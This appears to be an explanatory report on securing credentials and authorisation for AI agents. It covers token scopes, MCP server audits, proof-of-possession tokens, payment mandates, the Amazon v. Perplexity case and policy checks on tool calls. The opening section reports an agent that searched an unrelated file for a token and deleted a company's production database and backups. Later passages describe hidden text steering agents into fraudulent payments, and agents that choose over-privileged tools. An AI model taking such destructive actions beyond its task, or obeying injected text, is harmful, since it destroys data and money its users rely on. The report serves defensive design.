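| Withdraw | Who can revoke it, and how soon services find out | Services go on accepting it until it expires |

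### A token for managing domain names

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and searched for a token that would let it. The blog IP Carrier (2026) quotes Crane as saying that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task, and that the token was only for adding and removing custom domains. Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. One request removed the database and the backups attached to it in nine seconds.

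PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data from off-site copies, according to Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. No attacker was involved. The agent's bad choice would have done no harm if the token had been limited to domains, or if the agent had been unable to read the file. Only people at PocketOS knew what the token was for, and Railway could enforce only the permissions attached to it.

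### How much access goes unused

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a similar mismatch. A programmer connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of token whose scope is `repo`. In any repository open to the programmer, the agent then has roughly 40 tools, and 16 of them can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository, and a newer, fine-grained token could limit it to that access. But the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and people who expect this tend to issue the broad token at the start.

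Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to show how common excess access is. The first, that identities used only 1% of their permissions, comes from Microsoft's analysis of cloud accounts, which Joy Chik summarised on the company's security blog in March 2023. The second, that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, comes from a study by Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Both figures predate MCP and neither covers language-model agents, but they are good evidence that organisations give software in general more access than it needs, and those accounts and habits carry over to agents. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 2026 test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose the more powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

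Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client can end up requesting more access than it needs. If a tool server doesn't specify which scopes are required, the client requests every scope the server lists. MCP's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises servers to start clients on a few low-risk scopes and have them request more through step-up authorization when they need it.

Parkinson and colleagues would go further and lease extra authority by the minute. An agent would start with a small baseline and pay for anything more from a budget that refills over time. Writing would cost more than reading, and changing permissions more than writing. The price would also rise by a multiplier as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two:

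multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three properties is present and 3 when two are. The issuer would refuse to grant all three. Extra authority would expire with its lease, so nobody would have to remember to remove it. Nobody has yet tested whether showing a model these prices leads it to choose lower-priced actions, but the refusals and expiry dates would work even if it didn't.

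### What live MCP servers ask for

The measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers that Wei and Xiong cite comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP greeting, and kept those that answered correctly.

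| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. So 40.55% overstates the share of servers where a stranger could do real harm, though some open servers do pose a serious risk.

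A fixed key can be little better than no key. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a later audit of 414 internet-facing servers, found that 380 lacked OAuth and that many of the fixed tokens it documented were predictable or empty. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, 687 tools were described as able to run operating-system commands and required no credential.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one on each server, but the sample was not random. They considered only servers that let a new client register itself automatically. The most common flaw, on 114 servers, was in automatic registration itself, so this selection made it more likely to turn up. They also had to drop 316 servers because of strict company access controls, which probably removed some of the better-protected ones. OAuth has a poor record on the ordinary web too, where an earlier study that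 Zhou and colleagues cite found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 providers.

The registration flaw is easy to exploit. An attacker registers a client and gives their own web address as the destination for authorisation codes. The victim clicks a link, signs in on the genuine page and agrees. The server then sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the process and knows the secret. On 72 of the 119 servers, the consent page didn't show where the code would go, so even a careful victim had no warning. The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecates this form of registration, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software. Existing servers remain exposed until their owners change them.

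### Tokens that work in the wrong place

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707; Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) defines the `resource` field, in which a client names the service that should accept its token. If the authorisation server restricts the token to that service, a dishonest mail tool server can't use the assistant's mail token at the bank.

One token for several services is riskier than it looks, because its rights are every combination of its scopes and its audiences:

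{read, write} × {mail, bank} = read mail, write mail, read bank, write bank

The invoice assistant might need only to read mail and write to the bank. With this token it could also alter messages and read the firm's bank statements, and either service could use the token to access the other. Using a separate token for each service avoids both problems. When many customers share one service, Campbell and colleagues advise including the part of the address that identifies the customer, so that a token for one firm's data doesn't work on another's.

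The standard lets an authorisation server ignore the `resource` field and issue an unrestricted token, and it gives the server no agreed way to tell the client which restriction it applied. An IETF draft from March 2026, *Resource Token Response Parameter*, would add one. MCP requires clients to send the field and tool servers to check the token's audience, but WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both steps. The firm can test the audience check by sending its mail token to the bank's tool server, which should reject it.

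The same reasoning explains why MCP forbids a tool server from passing a client's token onward. If the bank accepted the assistant's own token, anyone who held that token could go straight to the bank and bypass the tool server's limits. The bank could also log the request under the wrong party. But the rule means that each tool server needs its own credential for the service behind it, and a server with many customers may end up holding credentials for all of them.

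### Keeping secrets away from the model

The model can copy any secret in its context, so instructions hidden in an invoice could get it to put the secret in an email or a web address. The host may also save the whole conversation in a log that many employees can open. As the PocketOS case shows, an agent that finds a key may use it even when nobody is attacking.

The model doesn't need the secret to choose an action. A credential broker, a program outside the model that holds the credentials, can add the right one afterwards:

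1. The model writes a call to the payment tool with an invoice number and an amount, but no credential.
2. The host checks the call and passes it to the broker only if it is allowed.
3. The broker obtains a token for that operation, attaches it, and sends the request to the address it has on file for the bank.
4. The broker removes any credential from the reply before the model reads it.

It matters that the broker uses the address on file, because if the model could supply the destination, an attacker's text could make the broker send a valid token to the attacker's website. Parkinson and colleagues similarly trust the component that issues credentials, but treat the model, everything in its context and the tool servers as potentially hostile.

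A broker protects the secret but does not check whether a request is legitimate. If the host approves the fraudulent payment of 480 euros, the broker attaches a valid token to it. A broker also does not help if the agent can reach other copies of the secret, so any passwords and keys in the agent's files have to be removed. Programs such as TruffleHog can find them, but somebody still has to remove them. Rented cloud machines often provide credentials at an internal web address, and an agent running on one can fetch them with a tool that opens any address, so the host should block the internal one.

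### The Salesloft Drift theft

Any program that stores credentials for many organisations is an attractive target for attackers. Drift, a chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft, was one such program. Companies put it on their websites to talk to visitors and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

Between March and June 2025 an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy large amounts of data out of customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's analysts told The Hacker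 News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The tokens were valid, so the intruder did not have to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or trick the chatbot. One victim, Cloudflare (2025), had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the credential also let the intruder export the text of the company's customer-support cases. A token that could only create new enquiries would have been far less useful to steal.

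### Tokens tied to a key

Drift's stolen tokens were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An issuer can instead bind each token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy of the token doesn't work without the key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard way to do this.

The client creates a private key and a public key. When it requests a token, the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. For each later request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement called a proof. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the key named in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign new proofs without the private key, and a service that records the unique numbers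 will refuse a copied proof.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains a payment's amount and account number. A thief who controls the host can also make it sign anything. And if Drift had kept its private keys in the same cloud storage as its tokens, the intruder could have taken both. Binding is much stronger when the private key is in hardware that signs with it but never releases it.

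### Renewing access

Short-lived access tokens usually come with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the client exchanges for a new access token. Refresh tokens deserve at least as much protection as access tokens. Campbell and colleagues point out that when a client requests an access token for only one of its approved services, the refresh token still covers the whole original grant. The Drift intruder also took refresh tokens, so an access token that expired after ten minutes would not by itself have ended the intruder's access.

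The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token after each use if the client is a program on the user's own machine, because such programs can't reliably keep a secret. If a thief and the real client both hold the same token, the server can detect the theft when the second of them presents it, and can then cancel the whole series of tokens. The theft may still go undetected while the real client is idle, which could be nearly a day for an assistant that runs once a night.

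### Browser agents and logged-in sessions

Many websites don't offer tokens for agents, so an agent that operates a browser on those sites uses whatever session the person has open. After a person signs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with each request. This session cookie is usually a bearer credential with no scopes. If the bookkeeper is signed in to the bank, an agent in that browser can try anything the bookkeeper can do there, from reading a balance to adding a payee.

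A broker can keep the cookie's value from the model, but it can't make the cookie narrower. The firm has several partial remedies:

- **A separate browser profile.** The agent gets a browser that is signed in only to the sites the task needs, so a malicious page can't send it to the bookkeeper's email.
- **A second account.** As with sites that accept only passwords, a second account with fewer rights is the best option where the site allows one, because the site itself enforces the limit.
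- **A filter on requests.** A proxy can block the pages for payments and account settings. Somebody must maintain the list of pages, and a redesign of the site can break it.
- **Fresh proof for serious steps.** Many banks require a code from the customer's phone before a payment. This helps only if the agent can't read the code, so it must not have access to the phone's messages.

If none of these is possible and misuse of the account could do serious damage, the person should carry out the final step. Some work shouldn't go to a browser agent at all. For example, a firm shouldn't give an agent a bank login that can move its whole balance, because the agent also reads web pages written by strangers.

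### Three credentials for the invoice assistant

This example compares what a thief could do with three different credentials if the firm has 60,000 euros in the bank. The host enforces the firm's limits of 500 euros a payment and 5,000 a month, so they don't apply to a thief who calls the bank directly.

| Credential | What a thief could do with a copy | Most money at risk | When it stops working |
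|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key with full access | Read statements, add payees, pay anyone | 60,000 euros, plus later deposits | When someone notices and revokes it |
| Ten-minute token with full access | The same, for up to ten minutes | 60,000 euros | After ten minutes |
| Ten-minute token for one payment | Pay one supplier the 312 euros already owed | Nothing that the thief can collect | After the payment or ten minutes |

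A permanent key can be stolen at any time during a 30-day month, or 43,200 minutes. If the assistant instead receives a ten-minute token for each of forty invoices, the tokens are exposed to theft for at most 400 minutes, less than 1% of the month. The exposure is normally much shorter because the assistant uses each token within seconds.

But the middle row shows that a short lifetime can't replace a narrow scope. Cloudflare's intruder copied the support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds, and the PocketOS agent needed nine seconds. A full-access token that expired after ten minutes would have given either one enough time.

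The one-payment token depends on the bank's tool server to compare the amount and account number with the token, and to record the payment so that the token fails a second time. The host also needs a longer-lasting credential to request these tokens. A thief who stole that credential could request a token for a different payment, unless the authorisation server checked for itself that the account belonged to a known supplier. The most valuable secret therefore still exists, but short-lived tokens move it to a place where fewer programs use it.

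If the bookkeeper has to approve a payment, the host should request the token after the approval. Otherwise the token may expire before the bookkeeper responds, and the firm will be tempted to extend its lifetime to a day.

### Why revocation is slow

Cloudflare's account of the Drift theft shows how much can happen before anyone revokes a credential.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
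| 17 August | The intruder copies the support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts the connections between Drift and Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

The revocation came three days after the last theft from Cloudflare. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported, didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Not everyone yet knew which tokens to revoke, either. The intruder had used tokens for a separate email connection on 9 August, but Google's investigation didn't confirm this until 28 August.

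Even when the right person revokes a token at once, services may continue to accept it. Many check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server, which is fast but leaves a revoked token usable until it expires. They can instead check every request with the authorisation server, but this adds a delay and fails whenever that server is down. A common compromise is to check with the server only for payments and other serious changes, and to use short-lived tokens for everything else.

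People also hesitate to revoke shared credentials. If six jobs share one powerful key, revoking it stops all six, so an administrator who only suspects a problem may wait for proof. Having a separate credential for each agent and service makes the decision much easier.

Revoking a credential prevents its future use but doesn't undo what has already been done with it. A bank doesn't return a payment because the token used to make it has been cancelled, and the recipient of an email still has it. Stolen text may also contain more credentials. Cloudflare searched the support cases an intruder had copied and found 104 of its own API tokens, all of which it then had to replace. Anything an intruder created may also remain. At Salesloft, the intruder added a guest user and set up workflows in the GitHub account, and changing a password would not have removed either.

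### A revocation test

A reviewer can measure all this directly. The test should use a separate test account if the bank offers one, or otherwise one-cent payments to another account the firm owns.

1. List every credential behind the assistant, including those held by its tool servers.
2. Copy the current access token to a second machine, without any private key, and try to read something harmless. If this works, the service accepts the token from anyone who holds it.
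3. Schedule a one-cent payment for later in the day.
4. Revoke the assistant's access the way the firm would in an emergency, and note the time.
5. Once a minute, try a read and a one-cent payment at each service with the old access token. Also try to renew it with the old refresh token, and ask the assistant itself to do both jobs.
6. Check whether the scheduled payment goes out, and whether any accounts, keys or mail-forwarding rules that the assistant created still work.

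Suppose the token was due to expire at 14:10 and the reviewer revokes it at 14:02. If the bank's tool server refuses the token straight away, revocation works there. If the server accepts the token until 14:10, the server is checking only the expiry time, and the firm should treat the token's full lifetime as its revocation delay. If the old token fails but the assistant can still make payments, another credential is in use. It is probably the tool server's own key to the bank, which the firm's emergency procedure has missed.

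## Proving to outside services that an agent has permission

So far the invoice assistant has dealt only with services where the firm has an account and an administrator can set up access. If the bookkeeper gives it a browser and asks it to buy a label printer from an online shop, the shop receives web requests from a sender it doesn't know. The shop never agreed to deal with agents and shares no authorisation server with the firm, so OAuth delegation doesn't help.

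The shop may want to know whether an agent is making the request, whose agent it is, and whether the bookkeeper approved this particular purchase. These need separate answers, because an agent can prove that it comes from a reputable company and still order a printer the bookkeeper didn't approve.

### Is this an agent?

Web software usually identifies itself in a header called User-Agent, a line of text that any other program can copy. Network addresses are not much more reliable, since many companies rent theirs from the same cloud providers. Secret keys would work, but an agent company would have to arrange one with every site its customers might visit.

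Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces these with signed requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft for an IETF working group. It works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds three headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the address of the public key, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and `Signature` contains the signature itself.
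3. The shop fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it fetched earlier, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the shop can use the address as the agent's name. It can log the agent's visits, limit them or block them.

A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If a shop blocks a company, the company can also start again at a new address.

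The draft requires the signature to cover the site's name but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who copied a signature with only this minimum coverage could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a hash of the contents, and it should do so for anything that costs money. The draft provides no way to revoke a key. If someone steals the private key, the company can remove the public key from its site, but shops will accept the thief's signatures until their stored copies of the public key expire.

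Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major say that a site learns nothing from a missing signature. The sender may be a person, or an agent whose maker prefers not to identify it. Web Bot Auth can therefore confirm that a sender is an agent only if the agent chooses to sign its requests.

### Whose agent is it?

A small shop may recognise few of the addresses in those signatures. Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, it lets merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but the merchant looks up the key in a directory that Visa runs, as the payments company Eco explains in *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. The shop can then rely on Visa's vetting instead of investigating each agent company.

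The agent can also send information about its user. Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* lists payment details and data showing whether the user has an account or has dealt with the merchant before. In VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, a Visa executive says that agents also tell merchants what they intend to do and which user they are acting for.

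Visa approves the agent, not each order it places. If hidden text on a product page causes an approved agent to order ten printers, the signature on that order will still be valid. The agent's statement of intent has the same weakness as the "purpose" field discussed earlier, because the manipulated model writes that statement too.

### Did the person approve this purchase?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements about a purchase, as evidence of approval. Google announced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. That version had separate mandates for the shopper's intent, the final basket and the payment. The newer specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the shopper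 is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for paying for it.

AP2 works inside a larger protocol that handles baskets and orders, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes how the two fit together. If either the shop or the "platform" (the application through which the bookkeeper uses the agent) doesn't support mandates, the purchase goes ahead without them.

The purchase of the printer would go like this:

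1. The assistant puts one printer in the basket. The shop returns the terms, one printer for 180 euros including delivery, and signs them.
2. The platform shows these terms to the bookkeeper, who approves them.
3. The platform produces a Checkout Mandate that contains the shop's signed terms, and adds a signature over the whole. Neither party can now alter the terms without invalidating a signature.
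4. The platform also produces a Payment Mandate for that checkout and a particular card.
5. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate. The Payment Mandate goes to the company that holds the card details and to the card network, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*.
6. Each recipient checks its mandate before the payment goes through. AP2 also defines a receipt for each mandate, which the parties can keep.

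If the bookkeeper complains a month later, the shop can check the complaint against these records.

| Complaint | What the shop can check | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "We ordered one printer, not ten" | The quantity in the Checkout Mandate | What the platform agreed to buy |
| "You charged us 230 euros" | The price under the shop's own signature | What price the shop offered |
| "Nobody here approved this" | The platform's signature | That someone used the platform's key |
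| "The agent chose the wrong model" | The model in the Checkout Mandate | Which model the order was for, but not who bears the cost |

The third complaint is the hardest to settle. If the platform keeps the signing key on its own servers and uses it whenever the model reports that the user agreed, the mandate shows only that the platform claims the user agreed. The mandate is much better evidence if the key is locked in the bookkeeper's phone, and the phone signs only after a fingerprint check on a screen that shows the terms. A shop that expects to rely on mandates should find out which method a platform uses.

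Mandates can also cover purchases that the user doesn't see in advance. An "open" mandate sets limits, such as any label printer up to 200 euros, and a "closed" one fixes the final purchase. An open mandate suits a bookkeeper who is away, but it offers less protection, because a misleading product page could still get the assistant to buy a useless printer for 199 euros.

### Codes tied to an amount and a payee

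European banks have had to link approval to particular payments since September 2019. Under EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a customer who pays online must normally prove their identity in two ways, for example with a phone and a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be valid only for that amount and payee.

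The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula, but a bank could use one of this form:

code = F(k, amount, payee)

Here k is a secret key that only the bank and the bookkeeper's phone hold, and F is a function whose output nobody can predict without k. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment of 312 euros to a timber merchant, but the assistant then follows instructions in hidden text and submits a payment of 480 euros to a fraudster. The bank calculates F(k, 480, fraudster), which doesn't match the code from the phone, and refuses the payment.

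A token with the scope `payments:create` would have allowed both payments. The phone also gets the payment details from the bank, so the model can't show the bookkeeper one payment while submitting another.

An AP2 mandate can also record the goods, which the European code doesn't have to do. The code would show that the bookkeeper approved a payment of 180 euros to the printer shop, but not whether it was for one printer or two. However, the European rule is law, while shops can choose not to support AP2.

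The rule doesn't help if the bookkeeper approves the fraudster's account without reading the screen, or believes that the supplier has changed banks. Its exemptions also let banks skip the code for some payments of up to 30 euros, and for payments to payees on a list that the customer has confirmed with full authentication. The list would suit the firm, because the bookkeeper could approve each regular supplier once and the assistant couldn't add a fraudster without the bookkeeper's phone. But no code would then tie approval to a specific amount, so the firm would depend on spending limits in its own system.

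### Amazon v. Perplexity

All of these mechanisms concern what the user or the agent's maker can prove. A service may respond that the agent needs the service's permission as well as the user's. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been arguing about this in court since November 2025.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant, which can shop for its user. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents could not use Amazon's store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had once agreed to stop sending agents there and had then gone back on that agreement.

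Much of the dispute was about identification. Perplexity chose not to send a User-Agent header that would have shown the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

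On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, that barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems. She found that Perplexity likely needed Amazon's authorisation even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the case.

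On appeal, the parties argued mainly about who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity said that the user's browser contacted them, much as Apple's Safari does when it fills in a shopper's address, and that its own servers never did. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers controlled what the Assistant did, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had consented.

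The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August and cancelled the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that this person was the shopper because the Assistant is a tool. The earlier Facebook decision did not settle the point because it had assumed that the company in that case accessed Facebook's computers. Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, courts resolve its ambiguities against liability, and Smith noted that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using the Assistant.

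Perplexity's victory was narrow. The court found that Perplexity probably didn't access Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to consider authorisation and did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's. Smith left open whether Perplexity might control an agent closely enough to count as having access, and whether it might be liable under other laws. An agent whose browser runs on its maker's servers might well fare worse, since those servers would contact Amazon directly. Amazon also remained free to regulate access through its terms of service.

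Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The case is back in the trial court, and this complaint is the latest reported step.

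Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, the evening before. Muse's users saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says it stores the credentials securely and the agent can use them without seeing them, which sounds like the credential broker described in the previous section. A broker keeps passwords from the model, but it doesn't resolve Amazon's objection to Meta having them at all.

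Amazon's contract argument seems stronger than its hacking-law argument, because its customers accepted its terms. For a firm that uses an agent, the practical risk is probably a closed account or a cancelled order. The bookkeeper should read a shop's terms before sending the assistant there, and place the order personally if the terms exclude agents.

The case also shows a weakness in voluntary identification. A Web Bot Auth signature would let Amazon block an agent just as easily as an accurate User-Agent header would. Agent makers therefore have little reason to sign requests to a shop unless it welcomes agents.

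### Proving permission without a name

Identifying an agent may also identify the person who uses it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives examples of people who use agents because of a disability, to manage a medical condition, or to look for new work without their current clients finding out. Records of an agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history does. A list of airline sites shows that someone may want to fly, but an instruction to the agent might also reveal their medical condition, their budget and that they have a job interview. If several sites receive the same identifier, their operators can combine what they know about the person.

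Flanagan argues that a service can often confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. The simplest way is to identify only the agent's maker. Meunier and Major advise against tying a Web Bot Auth key to an individual. If thousands of customers' agents sign with the same company key, the signature doesn't distinguish between those customers. A small firm that ran its own agent under its own key would lose this protection, because every site could recognise the firm.

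Selective disclosure lets a user prove some facts in a credential and withhold the rest. AP2's mandates use a format that supports it. The issuer combines each fact with a random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. To prove a spending limit of 200 euros, the user reveals that fact and its random number. The shop hashes them and checks that the result is in the signed list, but it can't work out withheld facts, such as the user's name, from the other hashes. Two shops that see the same signature can still tell that they have the same customer, so the issuer should supply a fresh credential for each shop.

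Blind signatures remove even that link. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed them in the 1980s, and an IETF standard called Privacy Pass uses them to let people show that a trusted issuer has vouched for them. In the RSA version, the issuer publishes a number e and keeps a matching number d secret, and raising a number to the power d undoes raising it to the power e. All the arithmetic is modulo a large public number. Leaving out some necessary padding, the user's software makes up a token t and a random number r, and the exchange is:

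user sends t · rᵉ

issuer returns (t · rᵉ)ᵈ = tᵈ · r

user divides by r and keeps tᵈ

A shop can raise tᵈ to the power e and check that the result is t, which proves that the issuer signed the token. The issuer never saw t, so even if it compares records with the shop, it can't tell which customer the token came from.

Such a token could show that a bank or an agent company vouches for the user, which may be enough to let an agent browse a shop or search for flights. It can't show that the bookkeeper approved a 180-euro printer, since the issuer signed it without seeing any details. It also leaves the shop with nobody to pursue if the payment is fraudulent. For purchases, it makes more sense for the shop to keep the approved terms and a reference number, while the bank keeps the matching name and discloses it only in a dispute. AP2's separate mandates could support this division, though a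 shop that has to deliver a printer will still need an address.

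## Checking each tool call against the task

A signed mandate lets a shop compare an order with what the bookkeeper approved, but most tool calls don't include such a specific approval. The scope `mail:send`, for example, covers every message to every recipient, so a valid token doesn't show that the bookkeeper wanted to send a particular message to a particular supplier.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". OAuth normally grants permission for the operator rather than a specific operation. Finer scopes don't solve this problem, because nobody can define a scope for every amount and recipient, and some amounts depend on figures the agent has yet to look up.

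Developers can add a check on each call, but they can't assume that their toolkit includes one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe Agent Toolkit, found that these toolkits control which tools an agent has but by default don't check the arguments of each call.

### What a policy check does

A policy check is code that runs between the model and its tools. For each call, it receives the grant, the tool's name and arguments, and a history of the task, including what the agent has read and spent. It then allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person to decide.

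The check has to run outside the model because hidden text that causes a model to make a payment can also cause it to classify the payment as legitimate. Ordinary code can also check a tool call more easily than a model's reasoning because, as Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent*, the call has a name and typed arguments, while the reasoning is free text. Given the same rules and the same call, the code always gives the same answer.

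The rules for a tool call can be in the token or in a separate policy program, and *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) sets up both for comparison. In the first arrangement, the token lists the permitted actions and resources. In the second, a service sends the token's contents and the request to the policy program for a decision, and refuses the call if the answer is missing or garbled. In both cases, people supply the permissions and the model can't add to them.

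A refusal need not end the task. By default, Progent returns an error message with the reason and a request to try something else. If it blocked the invoice assistant's payment to a fraudster, the assistant could still pay the day's genuine invoices.

### Comparing a call's effects with the grant

In the model that Wei and Xiong propose, an effect consists of an action, the thing it acts on, any recipients and any amount. "Spend 312 euros from the firm's account, paid to the timber merchant" is one effect. The grant contains a set C of effects that the agent may cause, and every call c has a declared set κ(c) of the effects it could have. The check allows c only if it meets four conditions:

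- **Effects.** κ(c) ⊆ C, meaning that everything the call could do is in the grant.
- **Obligations.** Any required steps, such as a manager's review, have taken place.
- **Data flows.** The labels on the data permit it to go to these recipients.
- **Budgets.** Enough money or other allowance remains, and the check can reserve it.

The declared effects depend on the arguments. A call that sends a summary to Alice has the effect "disclose the summary to Alice", and changing the address to Bob's changes the effect. Some services can't declare their effects in this much detail. If a mail service declares only that it may disclose a message to anyone, its calls don't fit a grant that names Alice, so the check refuses even a message to Alice. The check also refuses any tool that has no declaration. Until most tools have detailed declarations, firms can expect this rule to block a good deal of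 legitimate work.

Before the agent starts, the host can combine the declared effects of all the calls in a plan and make the same comparison for the whole plan. If any of these effects are outside C, the agent looks for a plan that needs less authority before it asks the user for more. The host still checks each call as it happens, because the agent may change its plan. The time each check takes grows with the number of clauses in the grant, not with the length of the conversation.

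### Why injected text cannot widen the grant

Wei and Xiong prove that hidden instructions can't get the agent more authority than its grant contains. The argument is short:

1. The check allows a call c only if κ(c) ⊆ C.
2. Hidden text can change which call the model writes. But the check works out κ(c) from the call it actually receives, so a changed recipient or amount also changes κ(c).
3. Hidden text can't change C or the declarations, because they reach the check as signed messages that don't pass through the model's context. A forged grant in a PDF has no valid signature.
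4. Whatever the text contains, therefore, the declared effects of every allowed call are in C.
5. If the declarations are true, every effect that actually occurs is in some κ(c), and so is also in C.

A major advantage of the proof is that it holds even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. It assumes that nobody can forge or steal the keys that sign grants and declarations, that every effect passes through a check, and that the declarations are complete.

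The last requirement is the hardest to meet. As described earlier, researchers who compared MCP tools with their code found undeclared side effects in about one tool in 40. Wei and Xiong propose that each service's operator, or an auditor it authorises, sign a declaration for a particular version of the service, so a declaration for version 3 wouldn't cover version 4. This would catch a tool that changed after someone had inspected it, but not one whose declaration was wrong from the start. They don't measure the system in use, so nobody yet knows how complete the declarations would be.

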